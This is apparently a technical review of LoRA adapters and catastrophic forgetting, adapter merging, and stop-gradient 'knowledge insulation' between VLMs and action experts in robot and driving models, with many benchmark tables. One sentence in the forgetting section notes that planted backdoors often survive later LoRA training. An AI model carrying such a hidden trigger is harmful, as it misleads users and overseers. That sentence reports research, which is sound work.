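Removing the adapter restores the base model's original performance. Studies of forgetting measure how much worse the model performs on old tasks while the adapter is active.

Biderman and colleagues found that general scores were 7 to 10 points higher with LoRA than with full fine-tuning after training on code, but less than one point higher after training on math. LoRA had the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting on code, but full fine-tuning tended to have the better one on math. *LoRA Without Regret* measures only learning, so its favorable results don't show whether LoRA reduces forgetting.

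In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tested whether LoRA retains more simply because it learns less. They compared it with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa, a small text model, using six tasks where both methods reached equal accuracy. LoRA still forgot less, but with a high learning rate, which makes each training step larger, it forgot more than full fine-tuning.

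Shuttleworth and colleagues traced much of this forgetting to what they call intruder dimensions. Any matrix can be broken down into directions, called singular vectors, each with a strength. An intruder dimension is a direction in the fine-tuned matrix that is unlike any in the original. LoRA often introduced strong ones, while full fine-tuning almost never did. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on math, the researchers reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Forgetting fell by a third, while accuracy on the new task fell by only 0.1%.

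The number of intruders had no clear relation to accuracy on the new task, so an engineer who chooses the learning rate by that accuracy alone could increase forgetting without noticing. This is a practical risk because LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, according to Thinking Machines Lab.

Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning seems to depend on the dataset. *Least but not Last* (2026) reports that LoRA forgot more on one dataset (6.6 against 5.3 points), at equal accuracy, and less on another (0.4 against 2.7). On the first dataset, starting the adapter from components of intermediate strength in the original weights reduced forgetting to between 2.1 and 2.8 points, with slightly higher accuracy. Methods of this kind generally move those components out of the frozen matrix, as Apple does, so the engineer needs a saved copy to restore the original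 model.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found that plain LoRA caused a substantial loss of old skills, and recovered about four points by penalizing changes that would affect those skills. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) still treats forgetting under LoRA as a problem to solve.

Retention is not always desirable, either. A backdoor is a hidden behavior planted in a model and set off by a particular trigger. According to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), backdoors often survive later training with LoRA, whereas full fine-tuning is more likely to overwrite them.

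### Merging and combining adapters

An engineer can compute W₀ + BA once and store only the sum. The merged model runs as fast as the original, which is LoRA's main advantage over bottleneck adapters. But after merging, the engineer can no longer switch the adapter off for a single request, or easily process requests for different tasks in one batch.

Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA from the merged weights recovers W₀. On a computer, rounding makes this only approximately true. With three significant digits, 9.98 + 0.034 becomes 10.0, and subtracting 0.034 again gives 9.97. Keeping a copy of W₀ avoids the problem. Someone who receives the merged weights without BA or W₀ can't undo the change.

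Another problem is that adapters that work separately can fail when combined. In the two-parameter system, a starts at 2 and b at 3, so y is 6, and the target is 10. One adapter adds 4/3 to a, and another, trained separately, adds 2 to b. Either adapter alone brings y to exactly 10. With both switched on, y is 10/3 × 5, or about 16.7, because each adapter was trained with the other parameter at its original value.

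Damage can also accumulate when adapters are merged one after another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. With LoRA, the model lost earlier skills faster than with full fine-tuning at every rank tested, and the lowest ranks did worst. The researchers attribute this to the intruder dimensions that each task added, and recommend keeping adapters separate.

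A later experiment with a sequence of tasks had the opposite result. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT forgot an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. Yet full fine-tuning ended with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5%, so LoRA must have learned the tasks less well in the first place. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Low forgetting alone is a poor reason to choose a method, because it can also result from learning the tasks poorly.

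### Apple's on-device adapters

Apple's 2025 system put a language model of about 3 billion parameters on its devices and used adapters on top of it for individual features. Apple trained the whole model before adding the adapters, and found that improving this general training helped every feature. App developers could train their own rank-32 adapters, which were about 160 megabytes each.

Each developer adapter worked with only one version of the base model. An update can break an adapter even if the base model's outputs stay the same, because the adapter depends on the model's internal weights. In the two-parameter system, suppose an update changes a from 2 to 3 and b from 3 to 2. The output is still 6, but the adapter that adds 2 to b now gives 3 × 4 = 12 instead of 10.

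Developers therefore had to train a new adapter for every version they supported, and each device downloaded the one that matched its model. Apple warned that this made adapters unsuitable for many apps and advised trying prompts and tool calls first. It then dropped support for developers' adapters starting with version 27 of its operating systems, as a reply in the developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirms. The last release of the training toolkit does not work with that version. Apple itself still uses specialized adapters on an image model in its third generation of models for some photo-editing features.

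### Phi-4-Multimodal

Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that handles text, images and speech using a frozen 3.8-billion-parameter language model. Images and speech each have their own encoder, connector (which Microsoft calls a projector) and LoRA adapter. For text alone, the language model can run without either adapter, which preserves its original abilities.

The vision adapter has 370 million parameters and the speech adapter has 460 million, together about 22% as many as the language model. The speech adapter has rank 320, so for a square matrix of the model's internal width, 3,072, it trains 21% as many numbers as the matrix contains. Microsoft reports that the design performs about as well on multimodal tests as fully fine-tuned models, and better than designs that, like *Flamingo*, add new attention layers to a frozen language model.

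The language model stays frozen throughout the multimodal training, while the other parts train in stages:

| Stage | Parts that train |
|---|---|
| Vision: alignment | Vision projector |
| Vision: pretraining | Vision encoder and projector |
| Vision: instruction tuning | Vision encoder, projector and adapter |
| Vision: multiple images and video | Vision projector and adapter |
| Speech: pretraining | Audio encoder and projector |
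| Speech: instruction tuning | Audio projector and speech adapter |
| Vision and speech together | Vision encoder, projector and adapter |

Microsoft says that engineers can add adapters for new kinds of input without affecting the existing ones, which is true if the existing adapters stay fixed. However, the last training stage retrains the vision adapter so that the model can answer spoken questions about images. Microsoft mixes language and vision data into this stage to maintain performance, so the vision adapter's earlier abilities depend on that data.

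## Stop-gradients between modules that train together

Freezing a model protects it but also stops it from learning. This is a serious limit in robotics, because a VLM trained on web images and text has not learned, for example, how far a robot should turn its wrist. Engineers can instead keep training the VLM and block only the gradient from the newly added action expert. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) called this method Knowledge Insulation in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* and tested it on robots at the company Physical Intelligence.

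### The trouble with a new action expert

Early VLAs such as RT-2 and OpenVLA represented movement as text-like tokens. Each token stood for one bin of a joint angle's range, and the VLM predicted the tokens one at a time. Physical Intelligence's research summary *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) describes this approach as too crude and too slow for precise movement. The company's π0 model instead uses an action expert to produce a whole stretch of continuous movement at once.

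The expert learns by flow matching, which trains it to turn random noise into an action. Suppose the correct value for one joint is 5 and the random noise is 1. Training mixes the two, for example half and half to get 3, and teaches the expert to output the direction from the noise to the action, 5 − 1 = 4. When controlling the robot, the expert starts from fresh noise and takes a few small steps in the directions it predicts.

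In π0, the flow-matching loss updates the VLM as well as the expert. Physical Intelligence found that gradients from the expert, which starts with random weights, slowed training and made the robot worse at following instructions. In one demonstration, a robot told to put a spoon in the dish container picked up a piece of trash instead. The company hypothesizes that the gradients disrupt the VLM's handling of language, so the system learns to rely on other correlations in the data first.

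### Two descriptions of the same movement

Knowledge Insulation trains the VLM and the expert together on recordings of robots performing tasks. The VLM learns to predict each movement as discrete tokens, while the expert learns to produce the same movement as continuous numbers. A method called FAST creates these tokens. It describes a movement as a mix of slow and fast waves, much as image compression does with a picture, and turns common patterns into single tokens. After training, the robot uses only the expert's output.

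The VLM also trains on web data, which here means examples of captioning pictures, answering questions about them and locating objects in them. The VLM is a version of PaliGemma with about 3 billion parameters, and the expert is a separate transformer with 300 million. Both have 18 layers, and each layer of the expert reads from the matching layer of the VLM.

During training, the VLM's input includes the tokens for the correct movement, and the expert could copy them if it could read them. Driess and colleagues therefore hide these tokens from the expert, which sees only the VLM's features for the images, the instruction and the robot's current position.

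### The stop-gradient in attention

The two modules interact only through attention. Attention gives every token a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. To process a token, the model multiplies the token's query by the keys of all the tokens it may read. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

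Let the subscript v mark the VLM's queries, keys and values, and e the expert's. Leaving out a scaling factor and the masks that hide certain tokens, one layer without insulation computes:

VLM output = softmax(QᵥKᵥᵀ) Vᵥ

Expert output = softmax(Qₑ[Kᵥ, Kₑ]ᵀ) [Vᵥ, Vₑ]

The square brackets mean that the expert's tokens read the VLM's keys and values as well as their own. The VLM's tokens do not read the expert's. Knowledge Insulation changes only the second line:

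Expert output = softmax(Qₑ[sg(Kᵥ), Kₑ]ᵀ) [sg(Vᵥ), Vₑ]

Here sg stands for the stop-gradient, so only the backward pass changes.

A small example shows why both the keys and the values need a stop-gradient. Suppose an expert token reads one VLM token and itself. Its query is 1, both keys are 0, the VLM's value is 4 and its own value is 0. The scores are equal, so each weight is ½ and the output is 2. If the target is 3, the loss ½(2 − 3)² has a slope of −1 at the output. Raising the VLM's value raises the output by half as much, so the value receives a gradient of −0.5. Raising the VLM's key shifts weight toward the value of 4, and the output rises at a rate of ½ × ½ × (4 − 0) = 1, so the key receives a gradient of −1. With a stop-gradient on the value alone, the key's gradient, which is the larger of the two, would still reach the VLM.

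In these terms, the zero gradient that Choghari and colleagues derive takes one line. Let L be the expert's loss and θ any weight in the VLM. Since θ can affect L only through the keys and values that the expert reads, its gradient is the sum, over all layers, of:

(∂L/∂sg(Kᵥ)) · (∂sg(Kᵥ)/∂θ) + (∂L/∂sg(Vᵥ)) · (∂sg(Vᵥ)/∂θ)

The first factor in each product measures how much the loss depends on what the expert reads at that layer, including any effect on the expert's later layers, and is usually nonzero. The second factor is always zero, so the sum is zero for any loss.

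The result fails if even one layer lacks its stop-gradients. If layer 10 lacked them, the expert's loss would update the weights that produce the VLM's keys and values there. It would also update the nine earlier layers and the image encoder, because layer 10 computes its keys and values from their output.

In some designs, the expert's gradients can reach the VLM through only one connection. *LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for laboratory robots whose expert reads only the VLM's final features. The features pass through a stop-gradient and then through a trainable layer that converts them to the expert's width. The expert's loss trains this layer because it comes after the stop-gradient.

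### What the barrier leaves open

The derivation shows that the expert's loss sends no gradient to the VLM. The VLM still changes under its own losses, and the expert has to adapt to those changes, just as b has to adapt to a in the two-parameter system. An expert therefore fits one version of the VLM, much as each of Apple's adapters fits one version of the base model.

The stop-gradient also does not determine which module does what. Physical Intelligence compares the VLM's image encoder to the visual cortex, its language model to the prefrontal cortex and the action expert to the motor cortex. But the VLM in this design learns to predict entire movements, so it learns motor control too. With this training method, the expert might do much of the motor control or little more than turn the VLM's features into smooth trajectories.

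The expert's loss can affect the VLM's updates even without sending it a gradient. Many training programs clip the gradient, which means they limit its overall length. Choghari and colleagues use a limit of 1. Suppose the VLM's gradient has length 3 and the expert's has length 4. If the program measures them together, as is usual, the combined length is 5, so it divides both by 5 and the VLM's gradient shrinks to length 0.6. Without the expert, the VLM's gradient would be clipped to length 1. Optimizers such as Adam cancel out a constant rescaling, but this one varies from step to step because the expert's gradient does. Clipping each module separately would remove the effect.

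### Why the VLM must also learn actions

Driess and colleagues say that stopping the gradient makes sense if and only if the VLM also learns to predict actions directly. If the VLM had no losses of its own, a stop-gradient would effectively freeze it, and the expert would have to control a robot using features that had never adapted to robots.

They tested that case by freezing the backbone, and the robot performed poorly. They conclude that a pretrained VLM's features are not sufficient for robotics. Freezing can still work after the VLM has learned about actions. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) describes how MolmoAct2, an open VLA, is trained. Its backbone first learns to predict action tokens, then stays frozen while the expert trains. A last stage updates the whole model.

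The frozen run does not show whether action tokens are necessary, because a VLM behind a stop-gradient could still train on web data alone. Hancock and colleagues, who dispute the benefit of insulation based on their later experiments, point out that the original study never tested insulation without action tokens.

There is good evidence that the choice of tokens affects the expert. When Driess and colleagues replaced FAST with simple bins, the robot performed worse, though still better than one trained on continuous actions alone. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, compared five kinds of action token while keeping the expert and the stop-gradient fixed. With a PaliGemma 2 backbone, their own tokens gave an average success rate of 59.0%, close to two other learned kinds (59.4% and 58.3%) and ahead of both FAST and simple bins. On one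 benchmark, the success rate was 61.0% with one learned kind and 68.5% with another.

The robots in that study never executed the tokens, and the expert never read them, so the tokens could affect the robots' behavior only by changing what the VLM learned to represent. Liu and colleagues designed their tokens so that the first one summarizes the whole movement. To predict it, the VLM has to form a rough plan from the images, the instruction and the robot's state alone, and it represents that plan in the features that the expert reads.

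### Tests on real robots

Driess and colleagues compared Knowledge Insulation with models that lacked one or more of its ingredients:

| Model | Losses that the VLM has of its own | Does the expert's loss update the VLM? |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | None | Yes |
| π0-FAST | Action tokens | There is no expert |
| Joint training without web data | Action tokens | Yes |
| Joint training | Action tokens and web data | Yes |
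| Knowledge Insulation without web data | Action tokens | No |
| Knowledge Insulation | Action tokens and web data | No |
| Frozen backbone | None | No |

Only the comparison between Knowledge Insulation and joint training isolates the stop-gradient. The comparison with π0 changes three things at once.

Each model made ten attempts at each task on a real robot. In one task, an arm in an unfamiliar room had to open a drawer, put three objects in it and close it. In another, a two-armed robot folded a T-shirt. In a third, table bussing, an arm had to sort 12 objects into one container for dishes and another for trash.

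Knowledge Insulation performed best on these tasks, but some of its leads were small given how few attempts there were. Physical Intelligence published p-values for two of the tasks. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

| Knowledge Insulation compared with | Shirt folding | Items in drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.083 | 0.049 |
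| π0-FAST | 0.782 | 0.030 |
| π0 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| Frozen backbone | 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The advantage over π0 and over a frozen backbone is clear, but the advantage over joint training is much less certain, since one p-value is just under the usual threshold of 0.05 and the other is above it. On table bussing, joint training also did well when the models trained on data from a single robot, but completed less of the task when they trained on data from many kinds of robot.

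On the drawer task, the joint-training model and π0 had trouble following the instruction. π0-FAST followed instructions well, but it moved slowly and often failed to open the drawer. On table bussing, π0-FAST took twice as long as Knowledge Insulation because it generates action tokens one at a time.

Results on public benchmarks were closer. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks with a real robot arm, Knowledge Insulation scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and π0-FAST scored 0.45. The margins of ±0.09 overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, Knowledge Insulation set records of 98.0% and 96.0% on two groups of tasks. On a group of longer tasks it scored 85.8%, compared with 94.5% for OpenVLA-OFT, a model that predicts all its actions in parallel.

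### Where the faster training comes from

On table bussing, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as Knowledge Insulation to reach similar performance. The action tokens are a more likely cause of this speedup than insulation, because π0-FAST learned as quickly as Knowledge Insulation without an expert or a stop-gradient. The comparison therefore does not support Choghari and colleagues, who credit insulation.

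Training on both kinds of action increases computation by about 20%. Driess and colleagues found that faster learning more than made up for this compared with π0. A stop-gradient can also reduce computation, because a training batch that contains only the expert's loss needs no backward pass through the VLM. The code from Choghari and colleagues has an option to skip that pass.

### Web data as another form of protection

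Driess and colleagues measured language following by checking whether a robot attempted the task it was told to do when other sensible actions were available. Stopping the gradient clearly improved language following when training included no web data. With web data, jointly trained models could also follow instructions well, so they got much of the benefit without a stop-gradient.

The result was similar when a mobile robot had to move household objects that were absent from its training data into an open drawer. Adding web data improved its performance most, and Physical Intelligence reports that the stop-gradient helped significantly when there was no web data. The two measures seem to protect some of the same knowledge, because web data keeps training the VLM's old skills and the stop-gradient removes one source of damage to them.

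Web data does not always provide this protection. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter version of the VLM Qwen3-VL fell from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture, after training only on robot data. Mixing in an equal amount of visual question answering data did not prevent the loss of general visual ability. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%, and a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. A VLM could fail in this way without causing a robot to pick up the wrong object, and the reverse is also possible.

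### Two further tests of the stop-gradient

Choghari and colleagues trained four versions of their robot controller, with and without insulation and with and without practice at naming the next subtask. All four learned action tokens. Each version made 150 attempts across six tasks:

| Success rate (%) | Insulated | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| With subtask training | 28.0 | 24.7 |
| Without subtask training | 26.0 | 17.3 |

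The insulated version did better both times, but each figure has a standard error of three to four points. The 3.3-point gap could easily be due to chance, while the 8.7-point gap is more suggestive of a real effect. The effect also varied by task. With subtask training, the insulated version folded towels successfully in 32% of attempts, compared with 44% for the coupled version. These models started from π0.5, a released VLA that could already produce continuous actions, so the experiment provides little evidence about the damage that an expert with random weights might do.

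*Wiring Matters* (2026) found a larger effect with another kind of module, an affordance head, which predicts how a robot can act on the objects it sees. A robot controller without the head had an average success rate of 93.1%. Adding the head lowered the rate to 85.5% when its gradient reached the backbone, but raised it to 96.2% with a stop-gradient. Without the stop-gradient, the controller with the head still succeeded every time when the target object was easy to recognize, and its failures came when it had to use the instruction to choose between alternatives. The stop-gradient here blocked the gradient from an auxiliary task, so the backbone kept its feedback about the robot's actions, which it loses when a stop-gradient is applied to an action expert.

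## What stopping the gradient costs in robots and driving

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that engineers use a stop-gradient to keep an untrained action expert from damaging the VLM. The stop-gradient also blocks useful feedback, because the expert's loss measures how well the VLM's features support the movements the robot will make. Two studies from 2026 tested the effect of removing this feedback, and in both the robot or car usually did worse.

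### Four versions of Wall-OSS-0.5

X Square Robot built Wall-OSS-0.5, an open VLA, by adding an action expert to a 3-billion-parameter VLM and training the two with three losses (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*). The VLM learns to predict action tokens and answer questions about images. The expert learns continuous movement by flow matching, and its gradient reaches the VLM.

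To test that last choice, they trained four versions from the same pretrained VLM for 70,000 steps each and ran them on five real-robot tasks. The score, called task progress, gives partial credit for each completed step of a task.

| Version | Action tokens | Does the expert's loss update the VLM? | Task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Insulated, then coupled | Yes | Only in the second stage | 49.6% |
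| Flow-only | No | Yes | 36.6% |
| Insulated | Yes | No | 31.9% |

The insulated version has the same ingredients as Knowledge Insulation, and it did worst on every task. Its expert learned more slowly than the coupled version's and finished with a higher loss, so it had trouble fitting even the training data. The version that dropped the stop-gradient partway through training recovered about 18 of the 25 lost points. All four versions answered visual questions about equally well, with the insulated one very slightly ahead. All four also trained on images and text, which may already have given the VLM most of the protection it needed.

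After the early part of training, the expert's loss supplied only about 5% of the VLM's weight updates. That small share may have mattered this much because small pushes add up when they keep the same direction. For example, over 10,000 steps, a push of 0.05 that always points the same way moves a weight by 500, while a push of 1 in a random direction at each step typically moves it by about 100.

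Yu and colleagues normally make ten attempts at each task, which would mean about 50 attempts per version. With that many attempts, chance is unlikely to explain the 25-point gap, but it could explain the 7-point gap between the top two versions. No version lacks both action tokens and the expert's gradient, so the experiment cannot show how far one can replace the other.

### What the full model gained and lost

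Yu and colleagues trained the full Wall-OSS-0.5 model with coupling and compared it with the VLM it started from:

| Test | Original VLM | Wall-OSS-0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| RealWorld VQA (questions about everyday scenes) | 59.2% | 44.2% |
| ERQA (questions about objects and their relations) | 38.3% | 32.8% |
| EO-Bench (understanding manipulation scenes) | 20.8% | 24.7% |
| Where2Place (choosing where to put an object) | 4.0% | 15.0% |
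| Embodied grounding (pointing to objects in a robot's view) | 9.0% | 30.8% |

The model lost 15.0 points on RealWorld VQA, a quarter of its score, and gained 21.8 on embodied grounding. Yu and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade for a robot, but their claim that the model keeps its broad vision-language ability is hard to reconcile with such a large loss on everyday scenes.

We can't tell how much of the drop insulation would have prevented, because there is no insulated version of the full model. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the action-token loss, which an insulated VLM is also trained on. In pilot runs, this loss substantially lowered scores on images from robots, so they added 12 million training examples made from robot recordings, such as questions about where an object is. The embodied grounding test also comes from robot recordings, so part of the 21.8-point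 gain may come from training on very similar material.

### Twelve versions of a driving model

Hancock and colleagues at NVIDIA, Princeton and Stanford tested the combination missing from the Wall-OSS-0.5 experiment. They trained a driving VLA with and without action tokens, and with and without coupling, in three training orders.

The 2-billion-parameter VLM processes the car's camera images and generates a short rationale for what the car should do. The expert takes the VLM's features as input and produces 64 pairs of acceleration and steering curvature values, which set the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. In the versions with action tokens, the VLM also learns to predict 128 tokens that encode the same path. The expert never receives these tokens, and the car doesn't use them.

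A language model's loss is usually an average over tokens, so removing the action-token loss could have accidentally given the remaining tokens more weight. In an example with 128 action tokens and 32 others, averaging over only the others would raise the weight of each from 1/160 to 1/32. Hancock and colleagues kept dividing by the original token count, so the VLM's other training had the same weight in every version.

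Each version trained for 300,000 steps in total. In concurrent training, the VLM and a new expert trained together throughout. In the VLM-first order, the VLM trained alone for the first 100,000 steps. In the expert-first order, the expert trained alone for that period while the VLM was frozen. About half the batches in joint training were image-and-text examples, whether or not the model was insulated.

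### Predicting recorded drives

The error in an open-loop test is the average distance between the path the model predicts and the path the car took in a recording. Under concurrent training without action tokens, coupling cut this error by about 26% on 1,434 ordinary scenes and 24% on 273 unusual ones. With action tokens, the difference was small, and insulation was slightly better on the ordinary scenes. Training one module first changed the size of these effects but not the overall pattern.

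Hancock and colleagues conclude that action tokens and the expert's gradient can partly replace each other. An insulated VLM without action tokens has no loss that directly concerns the car's future path. If the VLM's features leave out a crossing cyclist's speed, the expert cannot recover that information, even with more training.

Hancock and colleagues also used an automatic judge to compare the VLM's driving rationales with reference answers. With action tokens and concurrent training, 64.7% of the insulated model's rationales passed on ordinary scenes, compared with 64.9% of the coupled model's. Without action tokens, the insulated model did worse, at 56.6% against 63.5%. Insulation's largest lead was 45.8% against 38.8%, on unusual scenes after expert-first training with action tokens, but the margins of error overlap. Insulation therefore did not consistently improve the rationales.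 The comparison did not test the VLM's general knowledge, which could have suffered without affecting these scores.

### Driving in a simulator

In a closed-loop test, the model controls a simulated car, so its mistakes affect what it sees next. Each version drove 827 scenes five times. The main measure is route progress, the share of the route the car completes. The simulator ends a drive early after a crash or similar event, so unsafe driving also lowers this score.

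| Training order | Action tokens | Route progress: insulated | Route progress: coupled | At-fault collisions: insulated | At-fault collisions: coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent | On | 0.600 | 0.703 | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| Concurrent | Off | 0.425 | 0.601 | 18.7% | 12.7% |
| VLM first | On | 0.648 | 0.646 | 7.6% | 11.7% |
| VLM first | Off | 0.555 | 0.587 | 14.1% | 10.6% |
| Expert first | On | 0.597 | 0.625 | 6.1% | 9.7% |
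| Expert first | Off | 0.538 | 0.604 | 18.2% | 13.9% |

Under concurrent training, coupling raised route progress by 17% with action tokens and by 41% without them. The 17% gain is more surprising because the same two models had been nearly equal at predicting recorded drives. In those recordings, a human driver kept the car in a sensible position. A model that drives for itself can drift into positions the recordings rarely include, and coupling may produce features more useful there. Hancock and colleagues did not establish the mechanism.

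Coupling made no real difference when the VLM trained first with action tokens. This order, also used for π0.5 and MolmoAct2, gave the best result of any insulated version (0.648). It also gave the expert the fewest updates, about 97,000, compared with 145,500 in concurrent training and 197,000 in the expert-first order. Differences between rows may therefore not be due to the order itself. Comparisons between insulated and coupled models within a row don't have this problem.

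### More progress but more at-fault collisions

Without action tokens, coupling reduced at-fault collisions in all three training orders. With action tokens, coupling left them almost unchanged under concurrent training and raised them by more than half in the other two orders. Driving farther does not explain the extra collisions. After VLM-first training, the insulated and coupled cars both averaged 129 meters. After expert-first training, the insulated car averaged 115 meters and the coupled car averaged 120.

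After expert-first training with action tokens, the share of drives with any collision fell from 23.0% to 16.5% under coupling, but the share with an at-fault collision rose from 6.1% to 9.7%. An engineer who looked only at route progress or total collisions would choose the coupled model and could miss that it caused more crashes.

The insulated model from VLM-first training with action tokens left the road or caused a collision in 20.3% of drives, the lowest rate of all twelve models. The coupled model from concurrent training with action tokens, which made the most route progress, did so in 22.6%.

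### Simulated robot arms

Hancock and colleagues repeated the concurrent experiment with two robot-arm models, a re-implementation of π0.5 and a version of MolmoAct2. Each model attempted three simulated tasks 50 times each: stacking blocks on a tray, putting food in a bowl and placing a sponge on a frying pan. The action tokens were FAST tokens.

| Version | Task progress: π0.5 re-implementation | Task progress: MolmoAct2 |
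|---|---|---|
| Insulated, with action tokens | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| Coupled, with action tokens | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| Insulated, without action tokens | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| Coupled, without action tokens | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Coupling helped in all four comparisons, and it helped more without action tokens. But all the scores are low. A robot gets credit for moving its gripper to within 20 centimeters of an object, and one that did this for every object but never lifted any would average about 32%. The best models barely exceed that, so the scores are better evidence of whether a robot goes to the right objects than of whether it can finish a task.

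Models that other groups trained with insulation did better than the insulated models in this experiment. The released MolmoAct2, whose VLM was trained first, reached 32.9% after 1,000 steps of coupled fine-tuning. A published π0.5 model, trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, reached 40.0% in another group's evaluation. Hancock and colleagues mainly used a 350-hour dataset. An insulated VLM may need more data or a separate first stage to learn what it would learn directly through coupled training.

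The results for coupled robot arms seem to contradict those for Wall-OSS-0.5, where adding action tokens raised task progress from 36.6% to 57.0%. The kind of token could explain the difference. Yu and colleagues designed tokens that correspond to visual features as well as to movements. When they used FAST tokens instead, task progress on four real-robot tasks fell from 48.1% to 29.3%.

Hancock and colleagues ran all their closed-loop tests in simulation. They trained each version only once, because training a driving model took about 15,000 GPU-hours, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between runs. A difference of 0.176 in route progress is more convincing than one of 0.028, which could easily disappear if training were repeated.

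### Preparing the expert first

If coupling is harmful because the expert starts with random weights, another remedy is to train the expert before connecting it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *APT* that a new expert can first learn to predict movements from the images and ignore the instruction, and that its gradients then degrade the VLM's handling of language. This can happen because a robot recording contains many images and movements but usually only one instruction, which can often be guessed from the images. If a drawer is in view, for example, the instruction is probably to open or close it.

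A short calculation shows why training does little to prevent this. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the movement, and let H(x|y) be the uncertainty about x that remains when y is known. The most that the instruction can reduce the loss is:

H(a|v) − H(a|v, ℓ) = H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|v, a) ≤ H(ℓ|v)

The two differences are equal because both measure the information that the instruction and the movement share once the image is known. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction given only the image. If the instruction for a scene is "open the drawer" in 99% of recordings and "close the drawer" in 1%, this uncertainty is 0.08 bits. Ignoring the instruction then adds at most 0.08 bits to the loss, compared with up to 1 bit if the two instructions were equally common. The training loss can therefore be very low even if the robot always opens the drawer.

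Xu and colleagues first train the expert to predict movements from images without the instruction, keeping the VLM frozen. They then add layers that take the instruction as input, and resume training. By this point the expert has learned much of what it can predict from the images, so it can reduce the loss further mainly by using the instruction.

They tested the method on a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a named object and places it in a container:

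| Expert trained first? | Does the expert's loss update the VLM? | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| No | No | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
| Yes | Yes | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

Training the expert first made far more difference than the choice between coupling and insulation. With new objects, this training added 28 points to the coupled version's score and 16 to the insulated version's. With the training, the coupled version did slightly to moderately better than the insulated one in three of the four columns of results and slightly worse in the other. Xu and colleagues conclude that a robot can learn to follow new instructions without a stop-gradient.

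This is not a full test of Knowledge Insulation, because the insulated versions seem to have left the VLM unchanged, without the action-token training that Driess and colleagues consider essential. Xu and colleagues list fine-tuning the VLM as a separate option and use it only in the coupled versions. The apparently frozen VLM did surprisingly well with a prepared expert, given how poorly a frozen backbone performed in the original Knowledge Insulation experiments, although picking up and placing an object is simpler than folding a shirt.

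In LIBERO-PRO, a harder benchmark, either the objects change places or the instruction names a different object. With a prepared expert, coupling raised the average success rate from 19% to 27%. The insulated model π0.5 averaged 11% and almost never succeeded when the instruction named a different object. Because π0.5 also differs from the coupled model in architecture and training data, its lower score is weak evidence about insulation.

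With coupling and action tokens, the expert-first driving models reached a route progress of 0.625, below the 0.703 from concurrent training, so this result does not confirm that preparing the expert first is generally best. But APT aims to make a robot follow unfamiliar instructions, and the driving test does not require a model to choose between objects named in an instruction.

### Why the studies disagree

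Driess and colleagues found that their insulated model was at least as good as joint training on real robots, while Yu and colleagues found that insulation was much worse than joint training. Both trained the VLM on action tokens. The results conflict, but less than they first appear to, because the advantage of Knowledge Insulation over joint training was uncertain in the original tests. The driving experiment also supports training the VLM on action tokens, since doing so raised the insulated model's route progress in all three training orders.

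The experiments also differed in how much the VLM needed protection. The stop-gradient in Knowledge Insulation helped most without web data, but Yu and colleagues included image-and-text data in every version, as did Hancock and colleagues. They therefore tested insulation where the earlier results suggest it would help least, and where the loss of feedback from the expert would be easiest to see.

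The tests also differ in how much they depend on language. A test can reveal that a model has stopped using instructions only if it gives the robot a plausible wrong choice. Hancock and colleagues gave the robot arm only one instruction in each simulated scene, so a model that ignored instructions could still score well. *Wiring Matters* included tasks where the robot had to use the instruction to choose a goal, and the version without a stop-gradient succeeded only 62% of the time on them.

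Training order may explain why π0.5 and MolmoAct2 work well despite their barriers, since coupling no longer increased route progress in driving models whose VLMs had learned about actions first. Training order cannot explain the disagreement with Knowledge Insulation, which trained the VLM and the expert together. That disagreement could come from the amount of robot data, the kind of action token or the difference between real and simulated robots, and no experiment has separated these possible causes.

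A single study can even favor both sides. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), at the carmaker Li Auto and two universities, trained a VLA on about 5,000 hours of robot data, once with the VLM frozen and once with the expert's loss updating it. They then fine-tuned both versions in the same way for each benchmark:

| Success rate | VLM frozen during robot training | VLM updated |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus (familiar tasks with altered conditions) | 74.9% | 68.8% |
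| WidowX robot | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| RT-1 robot, matched visuals | 72.7% | 68.2% |
| RT-1 robot, varied visuals | 66.0% | 55.5% |

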